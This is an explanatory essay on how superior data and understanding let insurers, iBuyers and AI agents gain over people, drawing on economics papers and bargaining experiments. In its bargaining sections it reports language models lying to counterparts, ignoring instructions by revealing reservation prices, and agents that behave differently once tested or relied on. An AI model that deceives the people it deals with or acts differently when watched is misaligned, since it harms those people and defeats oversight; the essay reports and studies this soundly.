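If everyone knew that s was one-half, the insurer would like to charge people with unhealthy habits $2,500 for full cover and the others $2,100. But it can't check anyone's habits, so everyone would claim to have healthy ones. It does best by offering full cover at $2,260 and 60% cover at $1,380. People with healthy habits take the smaller policy and end up no better off than without insurance. People with unhealthy habits take full cover and gain $240 from their private knowledge. The insurer makes an average profit of $340 per customer.

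More generally, if the two groups' expected costs differ by Δ dollars and everyone knows it, the average profit is

500 − Δ/2 + Δ²/4,000

for differences of up to $1,000. Beyond that, the insurer sells only to the costlier group and makes $250. Profit is highest, at $500, when Δ is zero and a customer's habits say nothing about costs.

### Why the insurer hides some of what it knows

Suppose s is equally likely to be one-half or one-sixth. If the insurer announces which it is, it makes $340 either way. If it keeps quiet, customers still know their habits but not whether those habits make them cheap or expensive to insure, so they all expect costs of $1,800. The insurer can then offer everyone full cover at $2,300, and all of them buy, which makes it $500.

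The insurer could make even more profit if it could sell more cover to the cheaper group without anyone noticing. But if it steered people with unhealthy habits toward generous policies, they could infer that they were cheap to insure and refuse to pay $2,300. If the insurer tailored its menu of policies to each value of s, customers could infer s from the menu. Brunnermeier and colleagues call this a trade-off between obfuscation and price discrimination.

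The best compromise is less obvious when s can take many values. Suppose s is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. An insurer that never revealed s would leave customers assuming the average, one-half, and would make $340. One that always revealed it would average $319. The insurer does best by revealing s when it is above two-thirds and otherwise offering everyone the same policy. Customers who hear nothing then infer that s is between 0 and two-thirds and assume the average, one-third, at which habits carry no information. This strategy earns an average of $417.

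The insurer can hide only so much from customers who reason correctly. If it also hid higher values of s, the average would rise above one-third, and customers with unhealthy habits would again know they were probably the costlier group. Revealing the high values only roughly would not help either. Profit falls more and more slowly as Δ grows, so the insurer earns more from a mixture of large and small differences than from their average. Brunnermeier and colleagues prove that the best policy always divides the possible values in this way, unless the average already makes habits uninformative, in which case the insurer reveals nothing.

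The insurer must commit to its disclosure policy in advance, which a real company might find hard. According to the paper, further work by the same researchers finds that an insurer that does not commit in advance profits much less from its data, but only if customers draw perfect inferences.

Customers who reason this well don't lose money by buying. A person with unhealthy habits pays $2,300 for cover worth $2,100 when s is one-sixth and $2,500 when s is one-half, so on average they break even. The insurer's data give it a larger share of the gain from insurance, much as bargaining skill would, so the selection premise doesn't hold for these customers.

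### Customers who draw no inferences

Brunnermeier and colleagues also consider two kinds of customer who reason less well. A gullible customer believes whatever the insurer claims about s. Suppose s is really one-sixth, but the insurer claims it is 1. People with unhealthy habits then expect costs of $2,600 and will pay $3,100 for full cover, which is really worth $2,100 to them. The insurer sells nothing to people with healthy habits, who expect costs of only $1,000 but actually have high costs. Its average profit is $750 per customer, including those who don't buy. The profit would rise to $1,000 if the insurer could also sell policies that pay out more than the loss, as the paper allows.

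Each buyer is $1,000 worse off than without insurance, but most of this loss comes from the false claim. Full cover is worth $2,300 to these buyers if s is equally likely to be one-half or one-sixth, so at $3,100 they would overpay by $800 even in an average case. The other $200 is adverse selection, because the insurer sells to them when they are unusually cheap to insure.

A naive customer keeps their original belief, whatever the insurer's offers might reveal. If customers assume that s is one-half when it is really one-sixth, and the insurer can't sell more than full cover, its best menu is full cover at $2,420 and 20% cover at $500. People with unhealthy habits buy the full cover and lose $320 each, although nobody has lied to them. An insurer without the data would have charged them $2,260, so half of their loss comes from their own mistake and half from the insurer's knowledge of it.

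Customers' mistakes don't always help the insurer. If s is really five-sixths, people with unhealthy habits underestimate their costs and won't pay enough for full cover. The insurer would like to sell more cover to everyone else, but people with unhealthy habits would buy that policy too. So it offers everyone 80% cover and makes $320, less than the $340 an insurer without the data would average across all values of s.

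The paper doesn't test any of this on real insurance sales, but it suggests two patterns to look for. If customers reason well, insurers should often offer different groups identical menus, and if they don't, people with generous cover should tend to have low risks. The second pattern could also result from what economists call advantageous selection, in which cautious people buy more insurance and also take fewer risks. A convincing test would need to compare what customers say they expect to claim with the insurer's forecasts.

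The same reasoning applies to lenders that can predict default from data borrowers have never seen. In his Jackson Hole paper, Brunnermeier extends this reasoning to AI companies, which learn from the questions their business customers ask. A firm that asks an AI model to evaluate a possible takeover has already revealed part of what it knows by the time it gets an answer.

### Competition and forced disclosure

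*Supplementary appendix to Inverse Selection* (Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez, 2026) examines two changes that might help the customers. One is competition from ordinary insurers that don't know s and offer the menu that suits the average value of s. The other is a rule that forces the insurer to publish s. The table applies the paper's results to the example in which s can be anywhere from 0 to 1 and customers reason correctly. All figures are averages per customer.

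| Market | Insurer's profit | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One insurer, free to choose what it reveals | $417 | $4 | $421 |
| One insurer, forced to publish s | $319 | $66 | $385 |
| Competition from ordinary insurers | $357 | $120 | $477 |

Forced disclosure helps customers because those with high costs learn they have something to hide, and the insurer has to leave them some of the gain. But the total gain shrinks, because once customers know what their habits mean, the insurer cuts the cover it offers the cheaper group so that the costlier group won't choose the same policy. Some people who would have had full cover then get only partial cover.

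When insurers compete, customers with unhealthy habits can get full cover elsewhere for $2,260 and gain $240, so the better-informed insurer has to match that gain. It responds by revealing less. It now keeps quiet whenever s is below about 87%, up from 67%, and in those cases sells everyone full cover for $2,180. Customers know less about their own risk than they did without competition, but they are much better off.

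These results about competition require a limit on how much customers can gain from the ordinary insurers, and the example meets it. They also count against the premise about incidence, since even a competitor with no special data returns part of the profit to customers. But the ordinary insurers in the model always make the same offer, whoever accepts it. A real ordinary insurer might mostly attract people whom the better-informed insurer didn't want. It would then have to raise its prices or leave the market, and customers would lose the alternative that had protected them.

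### Asymmetric understanding

Brunnermeier uses "asymmetric understanding" for situations where the two sides don't share the concepts they would need to explain themselves to each other. The insurers and customers in these examples do share the relevant concepts, since both know what a medical cost and a correlation are.

He defines understanding relative to a particular question. Someone understands a thing if adding more correct detail to their picture of the world would not change their answer by more than an agreed margin. The question must specify which changes in circumstances the answer has to hold under. For example, a trader whose rule predicts interest rates well until the central bank changes its policy understood only how rates behaved under the old policy.

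Understanding between two parties is asymmetric if one can predict how the other will respond in the relevant situations, while the other keeps mispredicting the first even with the best model available to it. Being hard to predict is not enough to create this asymmetry. An erratic program is hard to predict but cannot predict the other party, and two AI traders that cannot predict each other are at no disadvantage relative to one another in this respect.

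Brunnermeier's main example is from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, played the Korean champion Lee Sedol. Professional commentators took AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game for a mistake and saw its value only later. The move contributed significantly to AlphaGo's victory.

Both Go players could see the whole board and knew the rules, so neither had private information. The commentators had all the same data and still misjudged the move. By contrast, two bond traders may disagree about whether the central bank will raise interest rates because they have seen different data. Each knows what the other means by a rise, so they could settle much of their disagreement by sharing the data.

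Brunnermeier also distinguishes asymmetric understanding from thinking more steps ahead, which economists study with games in which each player tries to guess what the others will guess. A player who thinks three steps ahead can beat one who thinks two, but both use the same kind of reasoning, and the loser can follow the winner's once somebody explains it. Brunnermeier argues that if AlphaGo had only calculated further along familiar lines, experts would have recognized the logic of the move as soon as they traced it.

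The example shows people misreading a program, but the definition also requires the program to predict people. AlphaGo needed to play Go well, and a strong move can win even when the player has not predicted the opponent's replies. Language models are better evidence for this part of the definition because they learn from a vast amount of human writing, including central banks' speeches and minutes, which gives them plenty of material for predicting people. People have no comparable record of how the models reach their decisions.

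### Why prices would be harder to read

Investors can learn from prices what informed traders know, as in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, but only if they roughly understand how those traders turn their knowledge into orders. Brunnermeier argues that when AI agents do much of the trading in ways nobody can follow, prices may still contain the information, but people won't be able to extract it.

In the earlier example of Kyle's model, the standard deviation was $10 for a share's value and 1,000 shares for uninformed orders. Suppose market makers believe an AI agent's signal is right only 60% of the time, so they set the price impact at a tenth of a cent per share, but the agent actually knows the value exactly. If the share is worth $10 more than its starting price, the agent buys 5,000 shares and pushes the price up by about $5. Its average profit is $25,000, five times what it would make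 if market makers knew how accurate its information was.

An observer who knew the agent's strategy could estimate the share's value to within about $2 by doubling the price movement. Someone who takes the price at face value will typically be wrong by about $5.

Uninformed traders lose $1,000 on average here, less than the $5,000 they would lose if market makers knew the truth, because their own orders move the price less. The market makers lose the other $24,000, so they would soon widen their spreads or leave, and the cost would then fall on everyone else.

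Brunnermeier also expects index funds to become less attractive, because they buy a fixed list of shares without researching them and rely on other people's research to have made prices roughly right. People would also be slower to buy during an unexplained fall in prices, because they could not tell whether the price was wrong or the AI agents had noticed something. Since those purchases normally help to stop a fall, prices would become less stable.

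### Objections

People often rely on things they can't explain by keeping track of results. Brunnermeier gives the example of aspirin, which went on sale in 1899. Scientists didn't explain how it works until 1971, and the explanation didn't change how doctors prescribed it. He argues that an AI agent, unlike aspirin, may adapt to the people testing it and behave differently once others start relying on its record.

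That answer is weaker for ordinary trading than for rare events. In the example from Kyle's model, the market makers expect total orders with a standard deviation of about 1,400 shares but would see one of about 5,100. Within a few rounds, they could tell that their price impact was too low without knowing how the agent thinks. An agent could avoid detection by trading less, but would then make less money. Records of past results are much less useful against an agent that behaves normally for years and acts differently in a single crisis. Brunnermeier is most concerned about such cases, including traders who maneuver a central bank into having to rescue them.

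People may also come to understand an AI's strategy later. Brunnermeier acknowledges that the asymmetry disappeared once commentators had worked out AlphaGo's 37th move. Human players became better and more inventive after AlphaGo's victory. So whether AI agents keep their advantage depends on whether they find new strategies faster than people can work out the old ones. Asking an agent to explain itself may speed this up, but its explanation comes from the same system and may not describe what produced the decision.

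Brunnermeier calls his policy discussion speculative and says he focuses on extreme scenarios to prepare for them. Nobody has yet measured how far AI's understanding exceeds people's, and he lists this as a task for future research. He notes that people keep some advantages over AI, including knowledge that is local, recent, private or hard to put into words.

### Home sellers who knew more than the algorithm

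The housing market is a test of those human advantages. From 2014, companies such as Opendoor, and later the property website Zillow, used pricing algorithms to make cash offers for houses within hours. These companies, known in the industry as iBuyers, had far more data on house prices than any homeowner, but the owners knew their own houses from living in them.

In *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020) studied these companies' transactions. The companies' share of sales in Phoenix, Arizona, rose from less than 1% in 2015 to about 6% in 2018. They paid 3.6% less than other buyers for similar houses, a discount of about $9,000, and resold about half the houses within three months. Their gross return was about 5%. Owners accepted the discount because an ordinary sale took about 90 days and many needed to move.

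A simple formula based on a house's recorded features, location and date of sale explained more than 80% of the price variation in iBuyers' deals, compared with 68% in other sales. Other buyers and sellers were evidently using information that the formula lacked, such as the view or the state of the house next door. An owner who knows that the view is poor or the house next door is run-down has a good reason to accept the algorithm's offer.

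A hypothetical example shows how quickly this can ruin the business. Suppose an algorithm values some houses at $250,000 and the company offers $241,000 for each. Half are worth $5,000 more than the estimate and half $5,000 less, and the owners know which. If every owner would give up as much as $15,000 for a quick sale, all of them accept, and the company pays $9,000 less than the average house is worth. Now suppose the errors are $15,000. The owner of a $265,000 house won't take less than $250,000 and refuses. Only the owners of $235,000 houses accept, and the company overpays by $6,000 for each one.

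iBuyers behaved as if they knew about this danger. In cities where they were active, they bought none of the quarter of houses that were hardest to price by formula. They earned their lowest returns on the relatively hard-to-price houses they did buy. Buchak and colleagues built a model of the market and estimated that iBuyers' share would fall from about 5% to just over 1% if they lost their ability to distinguish good houses from bad ones beyond the recorded features. Tomasz Piskorski, one of the researchers, writes in an article for Columbia Business School that a valuation error of just over 5% can make their market share collapse.

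Taking longer over each valuation would not solve the problem. In the model, a company that priced houses perfectly but slowly would have almost no customers, because sellers are paying for speed. In the newest version of the paper, Buchak and colleagues suggest that dealers have always been more common in the used-car market than in housing partly because cars are more alike and easier to price. Used cars, Akerlof's standard example of hidden quality, are therefore easier for an algorithm to price than houses.

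Zillow closed its home-buying program in 2021 after losing nearly $900 million, and its rival Redfin closed its own in 2022. Adverse selection may not explain all of Zillow's loss, because a company that owns thousands of houses also pays to maintain them and loses money if prices fall before it can sell.

Opendoor continued, and in The Motley Fool's *Opendoor (OPEN) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), its chief executive, Kaz Nejatian, said that the only owners who accept a very low offer are "people who know things that you don't know." Like the economists, he called this adverse selection. He planned to make higher offers and close the information gap with AI. Sellers would film their houses, and AI would assess the condition from the video and sound. This had cut assessment time from nearly a day to about ten minutes.

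By the summer of 2026 the strategy seemed to be working. In August Opendoor (2026) reported that it had met all four of its goals for the second quarter, and forecast that it would reach its profit target by the end of the year. But in the third quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Opendoor Q3 2026* (2026), the company bought 4,865 houses, about four times as many as a year earlier, and sold 2,728. It reduced the value of its unsold houses by $53 million, reported a net loss of $218 million and admitted that it was behind on its target. The share of its listed houses that had been on the market for more than 120 days doubled to 18%.

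Weak demand could explain these figures just as well as adverse selection. One way to tell would be to compare the houses Opendoor bought with similar houses whose owners turned down its offers. If both groups later sold for about the same price, the problem was probably demand. If the houses Opendoor bought sold for less, the sellers probably knew about faults the AI had missed.

Sellers can also influence what an algorithm sees. Zhang, Lu and Gui note in *iBuyer vs Agent* that iBuyers rely on information sellers report themselves, because a quick sale leaves no time for a thorough inspection. A video may show a stained ceiling, but the owner chooses what to film, and a video of an empty house won't show nuisances such as a neighbor's dog.

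## People bargaining with AI agents

Home-buying companies made offers to owners who knew more about their houses and could choose whether to accept. People are in the companies' position when they make an offer to an AI agent that knows more than they do about what it is selling. In other negotiations, both sides know what a deal is worth to them and hide only their reservation prices. A superior agent can then take more of the gain, but it can't make people lose from a deal that would have benefited them.

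### An offer that loses money when the seller accepts

*The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations* (Samuelson and Bazerman, 1984) studied the first kind of negotiation with a problem now known as "Acquiring a Company." A company is drilling for oil. Depending on what it finds, a share is worth anything from $0 to $100 under the present management, with every value equally likely. A buyer would run the company better, making each share worth 50% more. The buyer must make a single offer before the results are in, but the company will see them before it answers, and will accept any offer that at least matches what the shares are worth under its own management.

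Most people reason that the average share is worth $50 to the company and $75 to the buyer, so an offer somewhere in between should benefit both. Suppose the buyer offers $60. The company accepts only if its shares are worth $60 or less. The shares it sells are therefore worth $30 on average under the old management and $45 under the new, and the buyer loses $15. In general, an accepted offer of p dollars buys shares worth, on average,

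1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p

so the buyer loses a quarter of what it pays. The company accepts with probability p/100, which makes the expected loss p²/400, or $9 for an offer of $60. The best offer is zero. Akerlof's numerical case, in which buyers also valued every car at 1.5 times its worth to the owner, broke down for the same reason.

The company's owners gain $18 on average from a $60 offer, half from the buyer's better management and half from the buyer's loss. To answer the offer, they need the drilling results but no bargaining skill. A program that compared the offer with the company's value could do it as well as the most capable AI agent. Skill would help only in getting the buyer to offer more. An agent that persuaded the buyer to offer $75 instead of $60 would raise the buyer's expected loss from $9 to $14.

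Thaler (1988) reports in *The Winner's Curse* that more than 90% of Samuelson and Bazerman's participants made a positive offer, and most offered between $50 and $75. Playing for real money lowered the offers only a little. In a later experiment, 69 business students played 20 times and saw the company's value and their own profit or loss after each round. Only five learned to offer a dollar or less, and the others showed no sign of learning.

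Professional experience may not help either. Thaler describes an experiment in which managers of construction firms, which bid for contracts all the time, did no better than students in laboratory auctions. The researchers thought the managers had learned rules of thumb that worked only in their own business. If so, years of negotiating with human sellers may be poor preparation for bargaining with an AI agent that has different information.

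A buyer who understands the problem can sometimes do better than walk away. If the drilling results will eventually become public, the buyer could offer to pay 125% of whatever the shares turn out to be worth under the old management. Each side would then gain a quarter of that value, and the company's better information would no longer matter. This works only when both sides can later verify the value of what was sold.

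### What people overlook

Eyster and Rabin (2005) formalize the mistake in *Cursed Equilibrium*. A "cursed" player correctly predicts how often others will accept an offer, but underestimates how much their decisions depend on what those others know. The parameter χ measures this error, from 0 for a player who reasons perfectly to 1 for a player who infers nothing from an acceptance.

In the company problem, a fully cursed buyer knows that the company will accept an offer of p with probability p/100, but thinks this has nothing to do with what the shares are worth. The buyer therefore expects a profit of

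(p/100) × (75 − p)

which is greatest at an offer of $37.50. The buyer expects to make about $14 and actually loses about $3.50. For other values of χ, the buyer's offer is 150χ/(1 + 3χ) dollars, so someone who is only half cursed still offers $30.

Most of Samuelson and Bazerman's participants offered more than $37.50, so the theory doesn't explain the whole mistake. But it correctly predicts that people will sometimes offer too little. If the company were worth three times as much to the buyer, the best offer would be $100, because a higher offer brings in better companies. A fully cursed buyer overlooks this and offers $75. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares the theory with data from three versions of the game. People offered even more than a cursed buyer would where the theory predicts offers that are too high, and even less where it predicts offers that are too low. They came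 close to the best offer only in the version where cursed and rational buyers would make the same offer. Eagerness to buy alone would not produce this pattern.

People make this error even without an opponent. In *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, Charness and Levin (2009) replaced the company with 100 face-down cards numbered from 0 to 99. Participants made a bid and picked a card. If the bid was at least as high as the card, they paid their bid and received 1.5 times the card's number. Average bids still ranged from 29 to 39 across versions. Charness and Levin concluded that people have trouble working out in advance what they could infer from an event if it happened. When a simplified version was presented as a choice among lotteries, about 80% of people chose correctly.

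Presenting offers more clearly could therefore protect people. An offer of $60 for the company is a lottery with a 40% chance that nothing happens, a 40% chance of losing $30 on average and a 20% chance of gaining $15 on average. Few people would pay to enter that lottery. Software that advises buyers could easily show them these figures.

AI agents can make the same mistake when they are the less-informed party. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) put language models into auctions for an item worth the same to every bidder. Each bidder had only an estimate of the value, so the winner tended to be the one who had overestimated it most. This is the "winner's curse" in Thaler's title. Winners lost money on average, and their losses more than doubled as the number of bidders rose from four to seven. A rational bidder would have bid more cautiously against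 more rivals.

### When each side hides only its reservation price

Someone buying a sofa usually knows what it is worth to them. The seller's acceptance doesn't change that, so there is no adverse selection. Eyster and Rabin prove that cursed players do exactly as well as rational ones when a deal's value to each player doesn't depend on other players' private information.

Secrecy about reservation prices also causes some worthwhile deals to fall through. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, under very general conditions, no set of bargaining rules can ensure that every worthwhile deal goes ahead. Their result applies when a buyer and a seller each know only their own reservation price, and neither can be sure beforehand that a worthwhile deal exists. Both must be free to walk away and to misstate their reservation prices, and no outsider can be subsidizing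 the deal.

Buyers gain by pretending to value the goods less than they do, and sellers gain by pretending to value them more. Rules can make honesty worthwhile only by rewarding each side with part of the gain, but the rewards both sides would need add up to more than the deals produce. If each side's reservation price is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, the best possible rules achieve 84% of the potential gain. Under those rules, a deal goes ahead only if the buyer's reservation price is at least $25 higher than the seller's.

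An agent that can infer the other side's reservation price doesn't need to reward them for revealing it honestly. Suppose a car owner would accept $8,000, and buyers' reservation prices are equally likely to be anywhere from $8,000 to $12,000. The owner's AI agent names one final price to each buyer. If it knows only the range, its best price is $10,000, which half of the buyers accept. If it can place each buyer in one of ten $400 bands, its best price is the lowest in the buyer's band, except in the bottom band, where it is $8,200. The table shows the average results per buyer.

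| What the agent knows about the buyer's reservation price | Owner's gain | Buyer's gain | Gain lost because deals fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the $4,000 range | $1,000 | $500 | $500 |
| The correct $400 band | $1,810 | $185 | $5 |
| The exact amount | $2,000 | $0 | $0 |

As the agent's estimate improves, more cars are sold but buyers gain less. No buyer pays more than the car is worth to them, so the selection premise does not hold here. The conclusion that markets shrink also fails, unless negotiating is expensive. For example, buyers who had to spend $200 on an inspection before hearing the price would negotiate if they expected to gain $500 on average, but not if they expected to gain $185.

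Competition also protects people better in this kind of negotiation than against informed traders. If another owner offers an identical car for $8,500, no buyer will pay more than that for the first one, however accurately the agent has estimated what the car is worth to them. The large gains in the table require a buyer with no good alternative.

The table also assumes that buyers accept any price below their reservation price. Real people often refuse an offer they consider unfair, even when refusing costs them money. They can also make the first offer, or try to work out that the owner would take $8,000.

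### Programs that infer what others want

Programs can infer people's private values from what they accept and refuse. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested one such program in a three-player game. Each player started with ten chips of every color. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everybody, but each player had a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other color. A player who valued blue chips at 20 cents could sell them to one who valued them at 90 cents, and both would gain. Players took turns proposing trades, with nine proposals in all.

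The researchers wrote a Bayesian agent for this game. It began with every possible set of values for the other two players and, after each acceptance or refusal, ruled out those that didn't fit. It then proposed whichever trade offered it the highest expected profit. Groups of three Bayesian agents achieved 74–80% of the greatest possible total gain, depending on the number of colors. The experiment also included 216 people. In the version with three colors, groups of people achieved 59% and groups of language models 62%.

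The researchers never put people and machines in the same group, so these figures don't show that a Bayesian agent would beat a person. A high total means that the three players in a group together found more of the worthwhile trades. Against people, the Bayesian agent might have done worse, since it usually asked for more chips than it offered, whereas people tended to propose even exchanges. It also accepted any trade that gave it even a small profit, which a tough human opponent could have exploited.

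The language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024. They often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and some of their proposals would have lost them money. Other copies of the same model readily accepted their offers. People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in very different ways, and a person trading with GPT-4o might have gained from its generous offers.

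### Who gained when people faced AI directly

Newer models have done better against people, at least when the only issue is price. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), students at an elite US business school negotiated with GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. In one exercise, the students sold a property and GPT-5 bought it. Across the 68 negotiations in the main analysis, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus on average and the students took 39.7%. GPT-5 had a clear advantage with and without extra software that helped it track the negotiation and plan its next move.

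GPT-5 was always the buyer, so part of that advantage may have come from the role. Students did not play this exercise against each other, so it is unclear how much a human buyer would have got.

In a second exercise, the students and GPT-5 negotiated several terms of a job offer, and the researchers varied which side played the recruiter. In the 40 negotiations analyzed, the students took 53.8% of the surplus and GPT-5 took 46.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students had just been coached on this type of negotiation, so even a real advantage could have come from the coaching rather than from people being better at such deals.

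When a negotiation covers several issues, the total gain also depends on how well the two sides fit the terms to their priorities. In a similar job negotiation, pairs of students achieved 87% of the greatest possible total, while two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96%. If an agent's skill raised the total that much in a negotiation with a person, the person could accept 46% of it and be as well off as with an even split of what two students typically achieve.

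Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, found no such advantage for AI in a simpler game. In a laboratory in Osaka, 78 participants divided 100 points with either another person or GPT-5.4. The first player proposed a split, and the second could accept it or make a counteroffer. Each delay reduced the value of the first player's share by 40% and the second player's by 60%. If both players cared only about money, the first would offer 16 points, because the second could not get more by refusing.

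GPT-5.4 offered exactly 40 points in 253 of the 260 rounds in which it went first. People who went first against it offered an average of 38. In the basic version of the experiment, people accepted 86% of GPT-5.4's opening offers and it accepted 85% of theirs, so neither side was clearly ahead. In that version GPT-5.4 refused 20 opening offers, and each time its counteroffer would have left it with less than it had just turned down. It may have been punishing offers it treated as unfair, as people sometimes do, or it may have failed to account for how delay reduces the payoff.

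Fu and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Chen and Huang in which people played retailers and language models played their suppliers. The results mostly resembled those of negotiations between people. The exception was when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only formal offers, in which case the models obtained higher wholesale prices and a larger share of the surplus. This fits the idea that an agent gains most where a deal requires calculation under uncertainty, although the result may have other explanations.

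People may also give in to an algorithm because they overestimate it. Fu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shen and Jin in which consumers adjusted their counteroffers less when bargaining with an algorithm, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. The effect was stronger among participants from poorer backgrounds. The study used imagined scenarios, so it can't measure how much money people lose by deferring.

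Companies already use AI to bargain with people. According to Fu and colleagues, Walmart has used chatbots to negotiate prices and terms with suppliers, the fashion retailer ASOS has let customers haggle with a bot called Nibble, and the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu has an agent that negotiates between buyers and sellers. Neither the number of deals nor a company's reported savings would show how the other side fared. A supplier that accepted a lower price may have lost out, or it may have received something it wanted more in return, such as a longer contract. A company could find out by randomly assigning suppliers to human or AI negotiators and comparing the suppliers' profits as well as its own costs.

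### How people treat an opponent they believe is AI

People tend to offer AI less than they offer each other. In the Osaka experiment, they offered an average of 41.7 points to other people and 38.2 to GPT-5.4. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports a larger difference in a three-player bargaining game. All 2,234 participants were human, but the screen described some of them to the others as AI, so the experiment isolates the effect of the label.

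Groups of three divided 12 points, and any two players could make a deal without the third. The following table shows the average opening offers of people who faced one opponent with each label. Players did not know their own labels.

| Label of the person making the offer | Offer to "Human" | Offer to "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| "Human" | 3.33 points | 2.39 points |
| "AI" | 3.23 points | 2.58 points |

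In groups with both labels, players presented as AI earned about 18% less per round than those presented as human. Others left them out of deals slightly more often, but most of the difference came from getting worse terms when they were included. The gap showed little sign of shrinking over ten rounds.

Lower offers to AI could offset some of an agent's advantage, but a capable agent could refuse them. The human players labeled as AI had no special skill at doing so. Lower offers also give firms a reason to hide that their negotiator is a machine.

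In Godazgar and colleagues' experiment, telling people that the AI represented a human had little effect on the AI's earnings. In the Osaka experiment, it didn't affect what people offered, but it did affect what they accepted. People accepted 98% of GPT-5.4's offers below 50 points when its earnings could determine another participant's pay, compared with 86% otherwise. A seller's agent could therefore reduce refusals by emphasizing that it works for a family business, a claim people couldn't easily check.

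### Models that ignore their bargaining position

A good negotiator asks for more when the other side is desperate and less when their own position is weak. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do this. Copies of the same model negotiated over a house, with a buyer who would pay up to $235,000 and a seller who would accept as little as $225,000. People in an earlier experiment with the same house typically settled at $230,000. The researchers then strengthened or weakened the position of one or both sides by changing the deadlines and the alternatives to a deal.

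The models mostly did not respond to these changes. When copies of GPT-4.1-nano negotiated with full information about the house, they typically settled at $235,000 whether the seller's position was strong or weak. Copies of GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 in both cases. Some of the models also revealed their reservation prices early when acting as sellers, although their instructions forbade it. A person buying from such a seller could get the house for $225,000 without having to infer the reservation price.

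Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but they tested only four small OpenAI models. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), language models ran a simulated online shop for a year and bargained with simulated suppliers. They were scored on how much of the bargaining range they kept, with 0.50 for accepting the supplier's first price. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest at 0.81 and Kimi K2.6 lowest at 0.60. No model got prices down to the suppliers' costs, and only 73 of about 12,000 completed negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal.

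### Whether models will keep conceding

Language models' readiness to agree currently protects some of the people who bargain with them. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) cites a study by Kirshner and colleagues in which models bargained much like people but were more inclined to agree, which made the outcomes more efficient and less equal. Greater ability doesn't necessarily remove this tendency. In simulated supply negotiations between AI agents, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that a more capable buyer model tended to produce a more balanced deal rather than a better one for the buyer.

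Qian and colleagues suggest that models concede because they are trained on cooperative conversations, get no feedback on results while they negotiate, and have learned to avoid unequal outcomes. None of these causes has to be permanent. A firm can train a model to negotiate by rewarding it for better prices, which are easy to measure, and can run as many practice negotiations as it wants.

A firm may not even need to retrain the model. The system in the freight paper sets every price with a fixed formula and uses the language model only to word the messages, so even an agreeable model can't concede more than the formula allows. The generosity of today's models is therefore weak evidence of how the agents that firms choose to deploy will behave.

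An agent trained to make money from people would limit its demands, because people are willing to walk away. Walsh, in an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes a tournament between AI negotiators in which aggressive agents sometimes got better terms but more often failed to reach a deal, while warmth tended to improve results. In Zhu and colleagues' property exercise, about 92% of negotiations ended in a deal and GPT-5 took about 60% of the surplus, so it could expect about 55% of the surplus per negotiation, counting those that failed. An agent that insisted on 75% would have to close at least 74% of its negotiations to do as well.

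Better inference would weaken that limit. An agent that could tell who was likely to walk away could make those people generous offers and push everyone else close to their reservation prices. It would lose few deals, and an average across all its customers would hide how badly some of them had done. The greatest risk to people in ordinary bargaining therefore comes from an agent that bargains hard and knows about the person it is dealing with. Neither GPT-5 nor the Bayesian agent has yet shown both traits in an experiment with people.

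Training agents to win could also encourage them to lie. In Zhu and colleagues' contests between models, those that lied more than their opponents tended to take a slightly larger share of the surplus. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 50% in negotiations over price alone and 23% in negotiations over several issues. The researchers think price negotiations lead to more lies because claims about costs, urgency or other offers are hard to check. People who know what a deal is worth to them can still refuse to pay more than that, whatever an agent claims about a rival buyer. A lie about the goods is more dangerous, because it can make people pay more than the goods are worth to them.

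## When each side is represented by an AI agent

People who expect to do badly against an AI negotiator can use their own AI agent. If that makes the two sides equal, the premise about escape is false. But in experiments where agents bargain with each other, the side with the weaker agent usually gets a worse deal, and some agents work against the people they represent.

### A week of trading at Anthropic

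Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested trading between AI agents with people's real belongings. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 employees in San Francisco and gave each a $100 budget. Its AI model, Claude, interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. For a week, the agents advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system, and nobody could step in or approve a deal.

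Four copies of the market ran at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know about this difference or which of the four markets would count. The market that counted was an all-Opus one, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People then met to exchange the goods.

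In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus made about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. A typical participant made five or six deals, so having the weaker agent would have cost them about $14, plus the value of the missed deals.

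The price differences come only from completed deals, and Anthropic notes that they may overstate Opus's effect if Opus found better opportunities. But finding better opportunities would also be an advantage, the one the selection premise describes.

Participants rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. The averages could be near the middle even if some deals were unfair to buyers and others to sellers. Participants also ranked their results from all four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

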